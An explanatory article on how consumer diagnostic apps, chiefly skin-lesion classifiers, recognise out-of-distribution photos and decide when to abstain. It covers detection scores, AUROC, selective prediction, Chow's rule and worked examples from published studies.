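# How consumer diagnostic AI should tell lay users that an input is outside its competence

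## What does it mean for an input to lie outside a health app's competence?

Consumer diagnostic AI is software that people use to judge their own health without a clinician to interpret the result. Some phone apps rate a photograph of a mole. Some watches look for an irregular heartbeat in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and chatbots answer questions about symptoms. Most people who use these tools are lay users, who have no medical training. Developers build a tool from a collection of examples and measure its accuracy on similar ones, but users also send it blurred photos, cases of diseases missing from the collection and pictures of the wrong thing. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in skin apps, so most examples below come from dermatology.

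According to *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020), a safe diagnostic system withholds its diagnosis on cases outside its "validated expertise". The paper defines a machine-learning system's expertise by its measured performance on the kind of data it was trained on. An in-scope input is therefore of a kind, quality and condition that the developers built and tested the tool to judge. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input differs from the training data in a way that makes the output unreliable. The definition includes unreliability because every new photo differs in some way from the training photos, and most of those differences are harmless.

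A classifier with 92% accuracy still gets about eight in every hundred in-scope photos wrong. That figure doesn't apply to out-of-distribution (OOD) photos, and the classifier's accuracy on those is unknown.

### From a photograph to a percentage

To a computer, a photo is a grid of numbers. An image classifier passes the grid through a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose settings the developers adjusted on thousands of labelled pictures. The network boils the photo down to a shorter list of numbers, called features; the skin model that Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, describe uses 512 of them. A final step combines the features into one score for each condition on a fixed list. The scores can be any size, positive or negative, so a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

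$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score for condition $i$, and $e$ is about 2.718. An app might list only three conditions: ordinary mole, seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless warty growth) and melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer). Suppose a photo scores 6, 2 and 1 for these. Raising $e$ to those powers gives about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which total 413.5. Dividing each by the total gives the ordinary mole about 98%, the keratosis about 2% and the melanoma less than 1%.

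Now suppose the photo shows Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare and aggressive skin cancer that is not on the list. The app still displays "ordinary mole, 98%", because its three percentages must add up to 100 and none of them is for the missing disease. The 98% is a prediction confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, assuming the right answer is on the list.

Softmax also ignores the overall level of the scores. Subtracting 10 from each, which makes them −4, −8 and −9, gives exactly the same percentages. A photo that fits every condition badly can therefore get as high a top percentage as one that fits a single condition well.

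Developers can calibrate a model, which means adjusting it so that its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. If a calibrated model makes many predictions at 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be correct (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024, *Closing the AI generalization gap*). But developers check this on a particular set of cases, and the match may not hold for different ones.

A 2019 competition run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) tested how algorithms with a fixed list of diagnoses handle conditions outside it. The organisers supplied 25,331 training images in eight categories, all taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens for skin. They then added images of other diagnoses to the test set and asked the entrants' algorithms to put these into a ninth category, "not trained". Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial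 intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, report that the 25 best algorithms labelled 47.1% of those extra images as malignant. In a comparison with 18 expert dermatologists, the algorithms classed 6% of such images correctly and the experts 26%. These images were hard for the experts too, but much harder for the algorithms, which beat the experts in most of the other categories.

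The extra images made up about a quarter of the test, 2,047 of 8,238, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*. Researchers still sometimes leave them out. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, published in 2026, presents a classifier for the eight listed categories and scores it on the remaining 6,191 images. That is a fair way to compare classifiers on the eight categories, but it doesn't show how the classifier would treat the extra images.

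### How an input can fall out of scope

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists seven ways a medical image can differ from the training data, including the wrong body part, an unusual view and an unfamiliar group of patients. For a phone photo of skin, these reduce to roughly five.

| What differs | Skin example | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | A face or a pet, sent to a mole classifier | Far OOD |
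| Poor image | A mole out of focus or in deep shadow | Near OOD, or far if no skin detail is left |
| Different camera | A phone that renders colour unlike the cameras used for training | Near OOD |
| Skin tone or age rare in training | A child's eczema on dark skin, sent to a model built mostly on pale adults | Near OOD |
| Condition absent from training | A rare skin cancer that is not on the list | Near OOD |

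An input is far OOD if it is plainly the wrong kind, and near OOD if it is the right kind but contains something unfamiliar. Researchers draw the line in different places. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses "near" for classes missing from training and "far" for a different type of image, while Guha Roy and colleagues count poor-quality photos as far. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate term, "covariate-shifted", for images with familiar content but an unfamiliar scanner or viewing conditions. For lay users, the more important difference is that far OOD mistakes tend to be visible. Anyone can see that a diagnosis for a cat is wrong, but a wrong label on a real rash looks like any other result. Near OOD inputs are also much harder for detection software to catch.

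The face in the table is a real case from *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021). A seven-condition skin classifier was given portraits of 102 adults and labelled every one a vascular lesion, an abnormality of the blood vessels. It also assigned skin diseases to pictures of everyday things such as aeroplanes and dogs. The same problem occurred with audio, where a lung-sound model classified talking and laughter as crackles or wheezes.

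A model can be less accurate on photos from a new source even when it has been trained on every condition they show. Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues (2025), in *DermAI*, trained several models on one set of smartphone photos and tested them on two other sets, using only the six conditions the models had learned. Average accuracy fell from about 75% on the original set to about 50% on photos from a Brazilian hospital and 17% on a small, varied set called DDI. The sets differ in cameras, patients and skin tones, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop each difference caused.

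A photo can look fine and still mislead a model. In *Picking the Right Image to Classify*, Gröger, Weishaupt and colleagues (2026) ran nine image models on six skin datasets in which each case has several pictures. On average, two pictures of the same case got different predictions half the time. Some cases include pictures of different parts of the patient's body, which probably explains some of the disagreement. The pictures are ordinary clinical photographs, and Gröger and colleagues point out that an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would not flag them.

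Public dermatology datasets underrepresent dark skin and children. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.1 million images pooled from 29 public datasets. The two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, a standard scale of skin colour and reaction to sun, make up 5.8% of the images, against 43.8% in the paper's global baseline. Children make up 3.0%, against 31.2%. Hardly any of the images had a recorded skin type, so a model inferred it for nearly all of them. Companies also hold private data, which may be better or worse balanced.

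A gap in the data may not make a given model unreliable. Rikhye and colleagues tested a Google skin model on 2,500 cases from Stanford, a source new to the model. Patients had taken the photos in about a quarter of the cases. The model's accuracy was not significantly associated with age, sex or skin type. It did about as well on patients' photos as on clinic photos, with the reference diagnosis among its top three answers 71% to 74% of the time. An unfamiliar mix of diseases did lower its accuracy. When the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix in training, accuracy rose by 10.0 percentage points on clinic photos and 8.4 on patients' photos.

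That study excluded the few cases that its dermatologists could not diagnose, some because of poor images. On the clearest cases, where all three dermatologists agreed, the model did do better on clinic photos (82%) than on patients' own (72%). Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that every under-represented group is out of distribution (OOD) for every model, so developers have to test this for each model.

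Unfamiliar diseases are also common when taken together, though each is rare. In the teledermatology records that Guha Roy and colleagues used, 26 conditions account for about 80% of cases. Hundreds of others make up the remaining 20%, and some appear only once. If app users resembled those patients, about one in five would have a condition outside those 26.

### Three meanings of "not sure"

An app that displays "not sure" may be reporting any of three situations, and the user needs to do something different in each.

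Two known conditions may look alike. In the softmax example, changing the second score from 2 to 5.9 makes the result roughly 52% mole and 47% keratosis. Hong and colleagues call this doubt aleatoric, meaning that it comes from real overlap between the classes and more training data will not remove it. In the Stanford study, dermatologists as well as the model did worse on cases where the expert panel disagreed. Another photo of the same spot is unlikely to show which condition it is. The user needs information that the picture doesn't contain, such as the result of an examination or a biopsy. If one of the two conditions is dangerous, the user should act as though it might be that one.

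Or the picture may be unusable, which the user can fix by taking another. Bezerra and colleagues' app checks for blur, bad exposure and compression damage, and immediately prompts the user for a retake. *Beyond Blur* (Engel, 2026) cites an analysis of SCIN, a public Google collection of skin photos, in which dermatologists' confidence depended more on contextual information than on image quality. So even a sharp close-up may need a second photo from further back.

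The remaining possibility is that the case is unlike anything in the training data. A better photo would not solve this problem. The user should disregard the percentages for the listed conditions and have a clinician look at the skin. Hong and colleagues distinguish this distributional uncertainty from model uncertainty, where the training data cover the case but the model fits them poorly. Developers can work on either problem, but users can't fix either one, so the sensible response for them is the same in both cases.

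Mixing up these messages could do harm. If an app displays "please try again" for a disease it can't recognise, a conscientious user will keep taking photos. Two photos of the same case often get different predictions, so a later attempt may well produce a confident answer even though the model still can't recognise the disease.

Prediction confidence alone cannot distinguish these situations. It drops when two known conditions look alike, but it can stay at 98% for a disease that is not on the list. Some researchers therefore compute a familiarity score, which shows the user how closely the input resembles the training data. Park and colleagues call theirs a "confidence score", which can mislead because a high value means only that the input looks familiar, not that the diagnosis is right.

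### Why lay users are a special case

Much of the research on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs assumes that an expert is available. Hong and colleagues want a model to pass unfamiliar cases to a human expert, and Guha Roy and colleagues suggest deferring to a clinician. In a hospital, a clinician may review the case the same afternoon. An app used at home has nobody to pass the case to, so the user has to find an appointment and perhaps pay for it.

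Lay users also produce the input themselves. Park and colleagues expect them to send photos with poor lighting or framing, to use phones whose hardware differs from the devices used to collect the training data, and sometimes to submit something irrelevant by mistake. The tool therefore receives unusual inputs more often, and its users are less able to notice when an answer is wrong. A dermatologist who sees "ordinary mole, 98%" beside a suspicious lump can overrule it, but lay users often open the app because they can't judge the lump themselves.

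Users then decide alone whether to seek care. The worst outcome is false reassurance, where a user with a dangerous condition concludes from the tool's output, or lack of output, that they don't need care. One protection is safety-net advice, which the tool gives whether or not it makes a diagnosis. This advice covers which signs call for care, how soon to seek it and from whom.

### Declining to answer

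Abstention means the tool gives no diagnosis or risk rating for an input and tells the user so. In selective prediction, the model abstains unless a score, such as its prediction confidence, passes a threshold.

Such a tool's coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the average error among those answers. If 1,000 people send photos and the app answers 800 of them, 40 incorrectly, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. Developers can also weight errors by severity, so that a missed melanoma counts for more than a needless trip to the doctor. Raising the threshold for answering lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the score is good at identifying likely mistakes.

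Neither number measures what happens to the 200 people who got no answer. Selective risk could be very low even if every melanoma in the batch were among those 200, and whether those people then saw a doctor would depend largely on what the app displayed when it declined to answer.

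## How does a tool recognise an unfamiliar input?

An app that abstains below a threshold needs a number to compare with it. Prediction confidence, the obvious choice, can stay at 98% for a disease that isn't on the app's list, so researchers have proposed dozens of other detection scores. Each turns a photo into a single number. Developers work out the normal range of scores for in-scope photos and set a threshold near its edge, and the app abstains on any photo that scores beyond it.

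### Scores taken from the model's answer

The simplest method does rely on prediction confidence. Maximum softmax probability is the highest of the percentages that the model gives to its listed conditions:

$$s_{\text{MSP}} = \max_i \, p_i$$

If the app has low confidence in its best-matching condition, it treats the photo as unfamiliar. This method needs no extra training, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as still highly competitive with more elaborate ones. But the paper criticises the reasoning behind it, because doubt about which listed condition fits best is different from doubt about whether the right one is on the list.

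The energy score uses the raw scores before softmax turns them into percentages:

$$E = -T \log \sum_i e^{s_i/T}$$

Here $s_i$ is again the score for condition $i$, and $T$ is a setting with a default value of 1. Lower energy means a more familiar photo. In the earlier softmax example, scores of 6, 2 and 1 gave the same percentages as scores of −4, −8 and −9. Their energies are about −6.0 and 4.0, so any threshold between them would separate the two photos, which softmax can't do.

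### Comparing a photo with the training photos

Other methods work on the features that the network computes before it scores any condition. Photos of the same condition tend to have similar features, so each condition forms a cluster. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new photo lies from the nearest cluster:

$$M(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

In this formula, $f(x)$ is the new photo's features and $\mu_c$ is the average for condition $c$. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary within a cluster, and its inverse scales differences by that variation. Suppose one feature tracks redness and has a standard deviation of 3 among ordinary moles, while another tracks the sharpness of the border and has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two vary independently, a photo that is 3 units redder than average adds $(3/3)^2 = 1$ to the distance,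 while a border that is 3 units sharper than average adds $(3/0.5)^2 = 36$. The same difference therefore adds less to the distance when the feature normally varies a lot.

A nearest-neighbour comparison measures the distance from the new photo to its $k$-th closest training photo, whatever condition that photo shows. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, uses the tenth closest as the main setting and repeats the test with the first and the fiftieth. Because the method doesn't rely on clusters, it suits conditions that look different from one patient to the next, but the app has to store the features of its training photos.

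Gram matrices record which visual patterns occur together. Each layer of an image network has many channels, and each channel responds to some pattern such as a dark edge or a speckled texture. For layer $l$, developers arrange the responses in a grid $F_l$, with a row for each channel and a column for each position in the photo, and compute

$$G_l^{p} = \left(F_l^{\,p}\,(F_l^{\,p})^{\top}\right)^{1/p}$$

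When $p$ is 1, an entry of $G$ is large if two patterns tend to appear in the same places. Higher values of $p$ give more weight to the strongest responses. The developers store the lowest and highest value each entry reached on the training photos of each condition. For a new photo, the method adds up how far the entries in all layers fall outside the ranges stored for the predicted condition.

### How to read a detector's results

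The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen OOD photo as less familiar than a randomly chosen in-scope photo. A detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. Anything below 50% means the detector tends to score OOD photos as more familiar than in-scope ones.

AUROC summarises performance across every possible threshold, but an app uses only one. Researchers therefore also report the error rate at a 95% true positive rate. They choose the threshold that correctly classifies 95% of the "positive" photos, then measure what share of the other photos it wrongly classifies as positive.

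The error rate means different things depending on which photos count as positive. Suppose it is 60%. If in-scope photos are positive, an app that answers 95% of them also answers 60% of the OOD photos. If OOD photos are positive, an app that catches 95% of them also turns away 60% of the people whose photos it could have judged.

### Faces, aeroplanes and other people's moles

In 2021, Park and colleagues tested three of these methods on three health models. Two were the skin and lung-sound models that gave diagnoses for faces and laughter. The third used motion-sensor readings to detect Parkinson's tremor, and classified a significant share of healthy people's everyday movements as tremor.

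The table gives the AUROC for each kind of OOD input. The figure in brackets is the share of OOD inputs of that kind that the detector rejected when it accepted 95% of in-scope inputs. All figures are rounded percentages.

| Model and OOD input | Mahalanobis | Gram | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: faces | 100 (100) | 98 (95) | 80 (0) |
| Skin: everyday objects and animals | 100 (100) | 99 (95) | 58 (5) |
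| Skin: a second skin-tumour dataset | 58 (10) | 81 (26) | 76 (14) |
| Lung: everyday sounds | 99 (98) | 99 (97) | 57 (8) |
| Lung: recordings from another stethoscope | 86 (46) | 84 (42) | 61 (7) |
| Parkinson's: everyday movements | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 59 (0) |
| Parkinson's: healthy people imitating tremor | 100 (98) | 100 (99) | 96 (70) |

Mahalanobis distance flagged every face but only 10% of the images in the second skin dataset, where its AUROC of 58% was little better than guessing. Those images were dermatoscope images of skin tumours, like the training images, but the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 74% on them, so a warning would have been useful. Gram matrices did better on this dataset but missed about three-quarters of its images.

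AUROC alone isn't enough to judge a detector. The energy score had an AUROC of 80% on faces, yet it let every face through. The faces scored as less familiar than most tumour images, but the threshold rejected only images that scored as less familiar than 95% of tumour images, and no face did. Park and colleagues used the energy score without the extra training that its inventors recommend, so the method may work better than it did here.

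Data that resembled the training data weren't always hard to detect. Park and colleagues count the imitated tremor as close to the training data, but two of the detectors rejected nearly all of it.

The low figure for the second skin dataset may also somewhat understate how well the detectors work. Park and colleagues describe that dataset as an earlier version of the training collection, so some of its images may have been familiar. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found similar overlap in a test on scanned documents. One detector had an AUROC of 32.6% because the supposedly unknown type of document was in the model's training data. When Balachandran removed that type and retrained the model, the figure rose to 91.1%.

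### Training on some rare diseases to catch others

Developers who have a few photos of rare diseases can also use them during training. Guha Roy and colleagues tested this in 2021, treating 26 common skin conditions, each with at least 100 cases, as in scope and 199 rare ones as outliers. Two of the researchers describe the split in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy and Ren, 2022). They used 68 of the rare conditions for training, 66 for tuning the model and 65 for the final test, so every rare disease in the test was new to the model, as it would be in an app. The test had 1,192 samples of common conditions and 937 of rare ones.

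The standard way to use such photos is to add a single "reject" class to the list of conditions. The developers label all the rare diseases with it, and the model learns it like any other condition. The probability the model assigns to "reject" is then the detection score. But the model has to learn the 68 rare diseases as if they were one condition, even though they may have little in common.

Guha Roy and colleagues instead gave each rare training disease its own class, so that their model had 94 classes. Training then penalised two kinds of mistake, in what they call a hierarchical outlier detection loss:

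$$L = -\log p_y \;-\; \lambda \log P_{g(y)}$$

The first term is large when the model gives a low probability $p_y$ to the correct condition. In the second term, $P_{g(y)}$ is the total probability of the conditions in the correct group (common or rare), and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. For a new photo, the detection score is the total probability of the rare conditions.

An app might give a photo of an unknown disease a 40% probability of eczema and 20% for each of three rare diseases. Eczema is the top answer, but the rare diseases add up to 60%, so the app could abstain. It can do this without identifying the disease, as long as the disease looks more like the rare training diseases, taken together, than like the common ones.

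Roy and Ren report that the hierarchical loss modestly improved the AUROC, from 75.6% with a reject class to 79.4% with the same pre-trained network. With three other pre-trained networks, the gain was between 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points. They then combined several models that differed in their pre-training and loss. The best ensemble reached an AUROC of about 83%, compared with about 72% for the study's baseline.

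That ensemble was the best detector in the study, but it would still do a poor job of screening inputs for a consumer app. Its error rate was 61.4% at a 95% true positive rate, and Guha Roy and colleagues don't state which group they count as positive. If they mean the common conditions, an app that answers 95% of common cases would also give a common diagnosis to about 575 of the 937 rare ones. If they mean the rare conditions, an app that catches 95% of rare cases would turn away about 732 of the 1,192 people with common ones.

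### Why unseen diseases get through

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas won't solve the problem, because training rewards a classifier only for learning features that help it tell its listed conditions apart. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. Training hadn't required the network to distinguish cats from other furry animals, so dogs and cats had overlapping features, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of only 53.7%. A skin model that separates moles from eczema could similarly fail to recognise a rare tumour as unfamiliar if it looks much like a mole.

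Sometimes the features do contain the information that separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but the detector gives it too little weight. In tests on everyday images, Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best revealed a particular kind of OOD image. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked for one kind made other kinds harder to detect, so developers would need to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar photo to expect.

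*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in skin images. The researchers trained models on images without ink marks or colour charts and tested whether 40 detectors could spot images that had them. With Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, even though black ink would be expected to stand out more against reddish lesions. None of the 40 detectors exceeded an AUROC of 75% on green, purple and black ink, although the best reached about 97% on colour charts.

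Anthony and colleagues attribute this to the wide variation in colour among the training images. Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to whatever varies a lot, as in the redness example, so even a very strange colour adds little to the score. When they removed the features most sensitive to colour, the detection gap between colours shrank for several methods. The missed images mattered because the models' diagnoses were about 20 percentage points less accurate on images with purple ink and 9 points less accurate on those with black. Home photos seldom contain surgical ink, but the tattoos, plasters and nail varnish in them could cause similar problems.

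### Photos from an unfamiliar camera

Detectors have sometimes done well at recognising images from a different kind of camera. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021) trained a model on dermatoscope images and tested it on photos taken mostly with digital cameras and phones. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 74.4%, compared with 91.0% for their own method. Their method adds a small, calculated disturbance to each photo, then searches every layer for the group of responses that differs most from those to the training images. But a dermatoscope image and a phone photo look different even to an untrained person, so the result may not carry over to telling apart photos from two models of phone.

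The same study found that detectors flagged OOD photos of darker skin more readily than OOD photos of lighter skin, probably because the training images included so few dark-skinned patients. Detectors were right to flag all of these photos, so the finding doesn't measure how often they would wrongly reject an in-scope photo of dark skin, but it suggests that such errors are likely. Park and colleagues suggest that when a detector rejects a properly taken photo, developers treat this as a clue to what is missing from their training data.

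Tran found that training can also stop a detector from working. The study used a skin model trained to ignore the difference between dermatoscope images and a set of smartphone photos. Developers train models this way so that they work across cameras. Tran applied eight detection scores to 13 versions of the model, and nearly all had an AUROC of about 40%, which is worse than guessing. The smartphone photos lay closer to the model's clusters than new dermatoscope images did.

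Yet when Tran trained a simple classifier on the model's features, using examples from both sources, it could tell the sources apart with an AUROC of 72% to 81%. The model is an extreme case, because its training used the smartphone photos specifically to hide their source. But a developer who trains an app to cope with many phones can't assume that a standard detector will still flag an unusual one.

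### Have foundation models closed the gap?

Developers train foundation models on very large, varied collections of data, then adapt them to particular tasks. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), describes these models as "fundamentally bounded by their training data", although that data may cover more unlisted diseases than a few thousand skin photos would. The survey gives visually similar medical conditions as an example of the subtlest kind of OOD detection.

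*Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors built on CLIP, a foundation model that matches images with written descriptions. The paper's own method compares a photo, first as a whole and then in small patches, with phrases such as "a photo of a [disease]". Training also requires stand-ins for unknown diseases. Earlier methods used patches of background, but healthy skin is too easy to tell from a lesion. Lai and colleagues instead took patches from the edge of each lesion and trained the model to spread its probability evenly over the listed conditions for these patches. The detection score is still the maximum softmax probability.

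Lai and colleagues ran one test with 40 known skin diseases and 158 unknown ones. Their method had the best AUROC, 73.3%. Four other CLIP-based detectors that use text scored between 63% and 69%, and four that use images alone scored between 64% and 72%, so adding text gave no general advantage. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the photos of known diseases, their detector also accepted 74.5% of the photos of unknown ones.

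A smaller test, with four known and four unknown categories of dermatoscope image, gave better results. AUROC was 85.8%, and the detector accepted 56.1% of the unknown images. The unknown categories included two common skin cancers, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma.

These figures can't be compared directly with the 83% from 2021, because the photos and the lists of diseases differ. In Lai and colleagues' own comparison, the new method beat the best earlier one by about 1.5 percentage points on each skin test. This is slow progress, and detection of unseen skin diseases is still far behind the near-perfect detection of faces in 2021. Lai and colleagues tested only CLIP, and larger models may do better.

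Foundation models are difficult to test fairly. Anthony and colleagues left them out of their comparison because the pre-training data probably include the public skin datasets or similar images. A disease may be missing from an app's list and still have appeared many times in pre-training. This could make a detector look better than it is if the model has already learned what sets the disease apart, or worse if the disease just resembles what the model has already seen, as in Balachandran's documents.

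### Which inputs a developer can expect to catch

Detection works best when developers can collect examples of the unfamiliar inputs they want to catch. Because Tran's simple classifier was trained on photos from both sources, it succeeded where nearly all the standard scores failed. Balachandran found the same pattern in 19 tests outside dermatology. A classifier trained on examples of the unfamiliar class had an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without such examples matched it.

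Developers can easily collect photos of faces, pets and blurred moles, and they can borrow photos taken on other phones. An app should therefore be able to reject the wrong kind of object almost every time, and methods using Mahalanobis distance and Gram matrices did so even without example photos. Software can measure blur and bad lighting directly. Detecting images from a new camera is less certain, with results ranging from an AUROC of 91% to worse than guessing, so developers have to test the detector and the model together on each new device.

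Nobody can collect examples of every disease that users might show an app. *Mind the Rarities* (2026) presents a dataset of 6,354 skin cases covering 2,101 conditions, about three cases per condition. Adding conditions to the list an app can recognise would help, but most of these conditions are too rare for a model to learn well.

Suppose 1,000 people use an app with Lai and colleagues' detector, and 200 of them have a condition the app never learned, roughly the share in Guha Roy and colleagues' records. If the detector performs as it did in the 40-disease test, the app abstains for 51 of those 200 people and for 40 of the other 800. The remaining 149 people with an unlisted condition all receive a wrong diagnosis from the list. The app's acceptance of a photo as familiar is therefore little reason for a user to think that the right condition is on the list.

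## When should a tool abstain, and who bears the errors?

No threshold cleanly separates the diseases an app was trained to recognize from those it wasn't. With a strict threshold, the app turns away people whose photos it could have judged, and with a lenient one, it gives wrong diagnoses to people whose conditions it wasn't trained to recognize. To choose a threshold, developers have to decide how bad each mistake is.

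### Trading coverage for accuracy

A selective predictor combines a model $f$ with a selection rule $s$, which equals 1 when the app answers and 0 when it abstains. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the standard definitions of its coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$:

$$\phi = P\big(s(X)=1\big), \qquad R = E\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\,\big|\,s(X)=1\big]$$

Here $X$ is a randomly chosen photo, $Y$ is its correct diagnosis, and $\ell$ is the loss assigned to the model's answer. If the loss is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one, $R$ is the error rate among the photos that the app answers.

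Each threshold gives one value of coverage and one of risk, and plotting these pairs for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. The better the app's score, the faster risk falls as coverage drops. If the score is no better than chance, the curve stays flat, because abstaining at random removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion. Some developers fix the coverage in advance, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that their best policy is to answer the photos with the lowest expected error until they reach that coverage.

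*Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) measured this curve for models that classify skin lesions as malignant or non-malignant. The study pooled about 92,000 images from 18 sources, most taken through a dermatoscope. An ensemble of five networks got 7.4% of the test images wrong when it answered on all of them. When it abstained on the 20% it was least certain about, its error rate on the rest fell to 2.5%.

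For 1,000 images, mistakes would drop from 74 to 20. The 200 withheld images would include the other 54 mistakes and 146 correct answers, so the ensemble would withhold nearly three correct answers for every mistake it avoids.

### Chow's rule

Whether that is a good trade depends on the costs. Chow's rule, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces to a 1957 paper, compares them directly. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs $c$. If the model gives its top condition a probability of $\max_i p_i$, the expected cost of answering is the probability that this condition is wrong. The model should answer only if

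$$1 - \max_i p_i < c$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$, where the model answers whenever its confidence is above 80%. The decision is the same at 88% confidence as at 96%.

The same reasoning works when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as abstaining, and a photo has a 97% chance of showing an ordinary mole and a 3% chance of showing a melanoma. The expected harm of answering "ordinary mole" is 0.03 × 50, or 1.5 times the harm of abstaining, so the app should not give that answer even though it is 97% confident.

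### Why confidence fails for unlisted diseases

Chow's rule gives the best possible decisions if the model's probabilities are correct, but they aren't correct for a disease missing from the app's list. In the earlier example, the app labelled a Merkel cell carcinoma "ordinary mole, 98%". Under Chow's rule, the expected loss from that answer would be 0.02, but the answer is certain to be wrong, so the actual loss is 1.

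*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) shows that better training on the listed conditions would not stop a model from being overconfident about unlisted ones. Suppose a photo has a 9% chance of showing a mole, a 1% chance of showing a keratosis and a 90% chance of showing an unlisted tumour. A model trained only on moles and keratoses has to divide 100% between them, so even if it gets their relative chances exactly right, it reports a 90% chance of a mole. The model inflates the percentages for the listed conditions more as the unlisted one becomes more likely.

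Or suppose a photo is equally likely to show any of three listed conditions. The model assigns 33% to each, whether the chance of an unlisted disease is 10% or 97%, so no confidence threshold can separate a photo with the lower chance from one with the higher.

Narasimhan and colleagues derive the best rule for an app that faces both ordinary mistakes and unfamiliar photos. It should abstain when

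$$(1-a-b)\,\big(1-\max_i p_i\big) \;+\; b\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} \;>\; a$$

The weight $a$ is the penalty for abstaining on an in-scope photo, $b$ is the penalty for answering an out-of-distribution (OOD) one, and $1-a-b$ is the penalty for misdiagnosing an in-scope one. The weights also reflect how common OOD photos are. The fraction measures how much more often a photo like this one appears among OOD photos than among in-scope ones. If $b$ is zero, the fraction drops out, leaving only Chow's rule.

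Suppose $a$ is 0.2, $b$ is 0.3, and the app's top confidence for a photo is 98%. If photos like it are a tenth as common among OOD photos as among in-distribution photos, the left side is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the app answers. If they are twice as common among OOD photos, the left side is 0.61, and the app abstains even though its confidence is still 98%.

Developers can't calculate that fraction exactly, because they don't know what every OOD photo will look like, but they can use one of the detection scores from the previous section instead. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) suggests pairing a score that predicts misdiagnosis well with one that recognises unfamiliar inputs well. But *SCOD* (2024) proves that in-scope data alone are not enough to learn the best rule reliably in every case. Its method also needs an unlabelled mixture of in-scope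 and OOD examples. For an app, the photos that users send in could provide that mixture, if users agree.

The simplest design has two thresholds, and the app answers only if a photo passes both. This is slightly worse than the combined rule, because a photo that only just passes each test still gets an answer. But because the tests are separate, the app can tell the user which problem it found, either that two conditions look alike or that the photo is unlike the app's training data.

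Some confident mistakes get past both thresholds. Koole and colleagues ranked in-scope images by how many of their methods misdiagnosed them. Uncertainty generally rose with difficulty but dipped on the images that nearly every method got wrong. Those images came from the same collections as the training data, so a familiarity score would probably not flag them either.

### A worked example with 1,000 photos

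The numbers in this example are illustrative. An app receives 1,000 photos, of which 800 are in scope and 200 show conditions missing from its list. Its familiarity threshold accepts 95% of the in-scope photos. The table compares a detector that flags 40% of the photos showing unlisted conditions with one that flags 99%.

| | 40% caught | 99% caught |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope photos answered | 760 | 760 |
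| In-scope photos refused | 40 | 40 |
| OOD photos answered | 120 | 2 |
| OOD photos refused | 80 | 198 |
| Share of answers given to OOD photos | 14% | 0.3% |
| Share of abstentions that are mistaken | 33% | 17% |

At best, Guha Roy and colleagues caught close to 40% of rare skin diseases, if their error rate treats common conditions as the "positive" group. Detectors have caught 99% of inputs only when those inputs were as obviously wrong as faces.

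Suppose the classifier also misdiagnoses 8% of the in-scope photos it answers, which is about 61 people. With the weaker detector, 181 of the 880 answers are wrong, a selective risk of about 21%. With the stronger detector, the selective risk is about 8%. A developer who tested the app only on in-scope photos would report an error rate of 8% with either detector.

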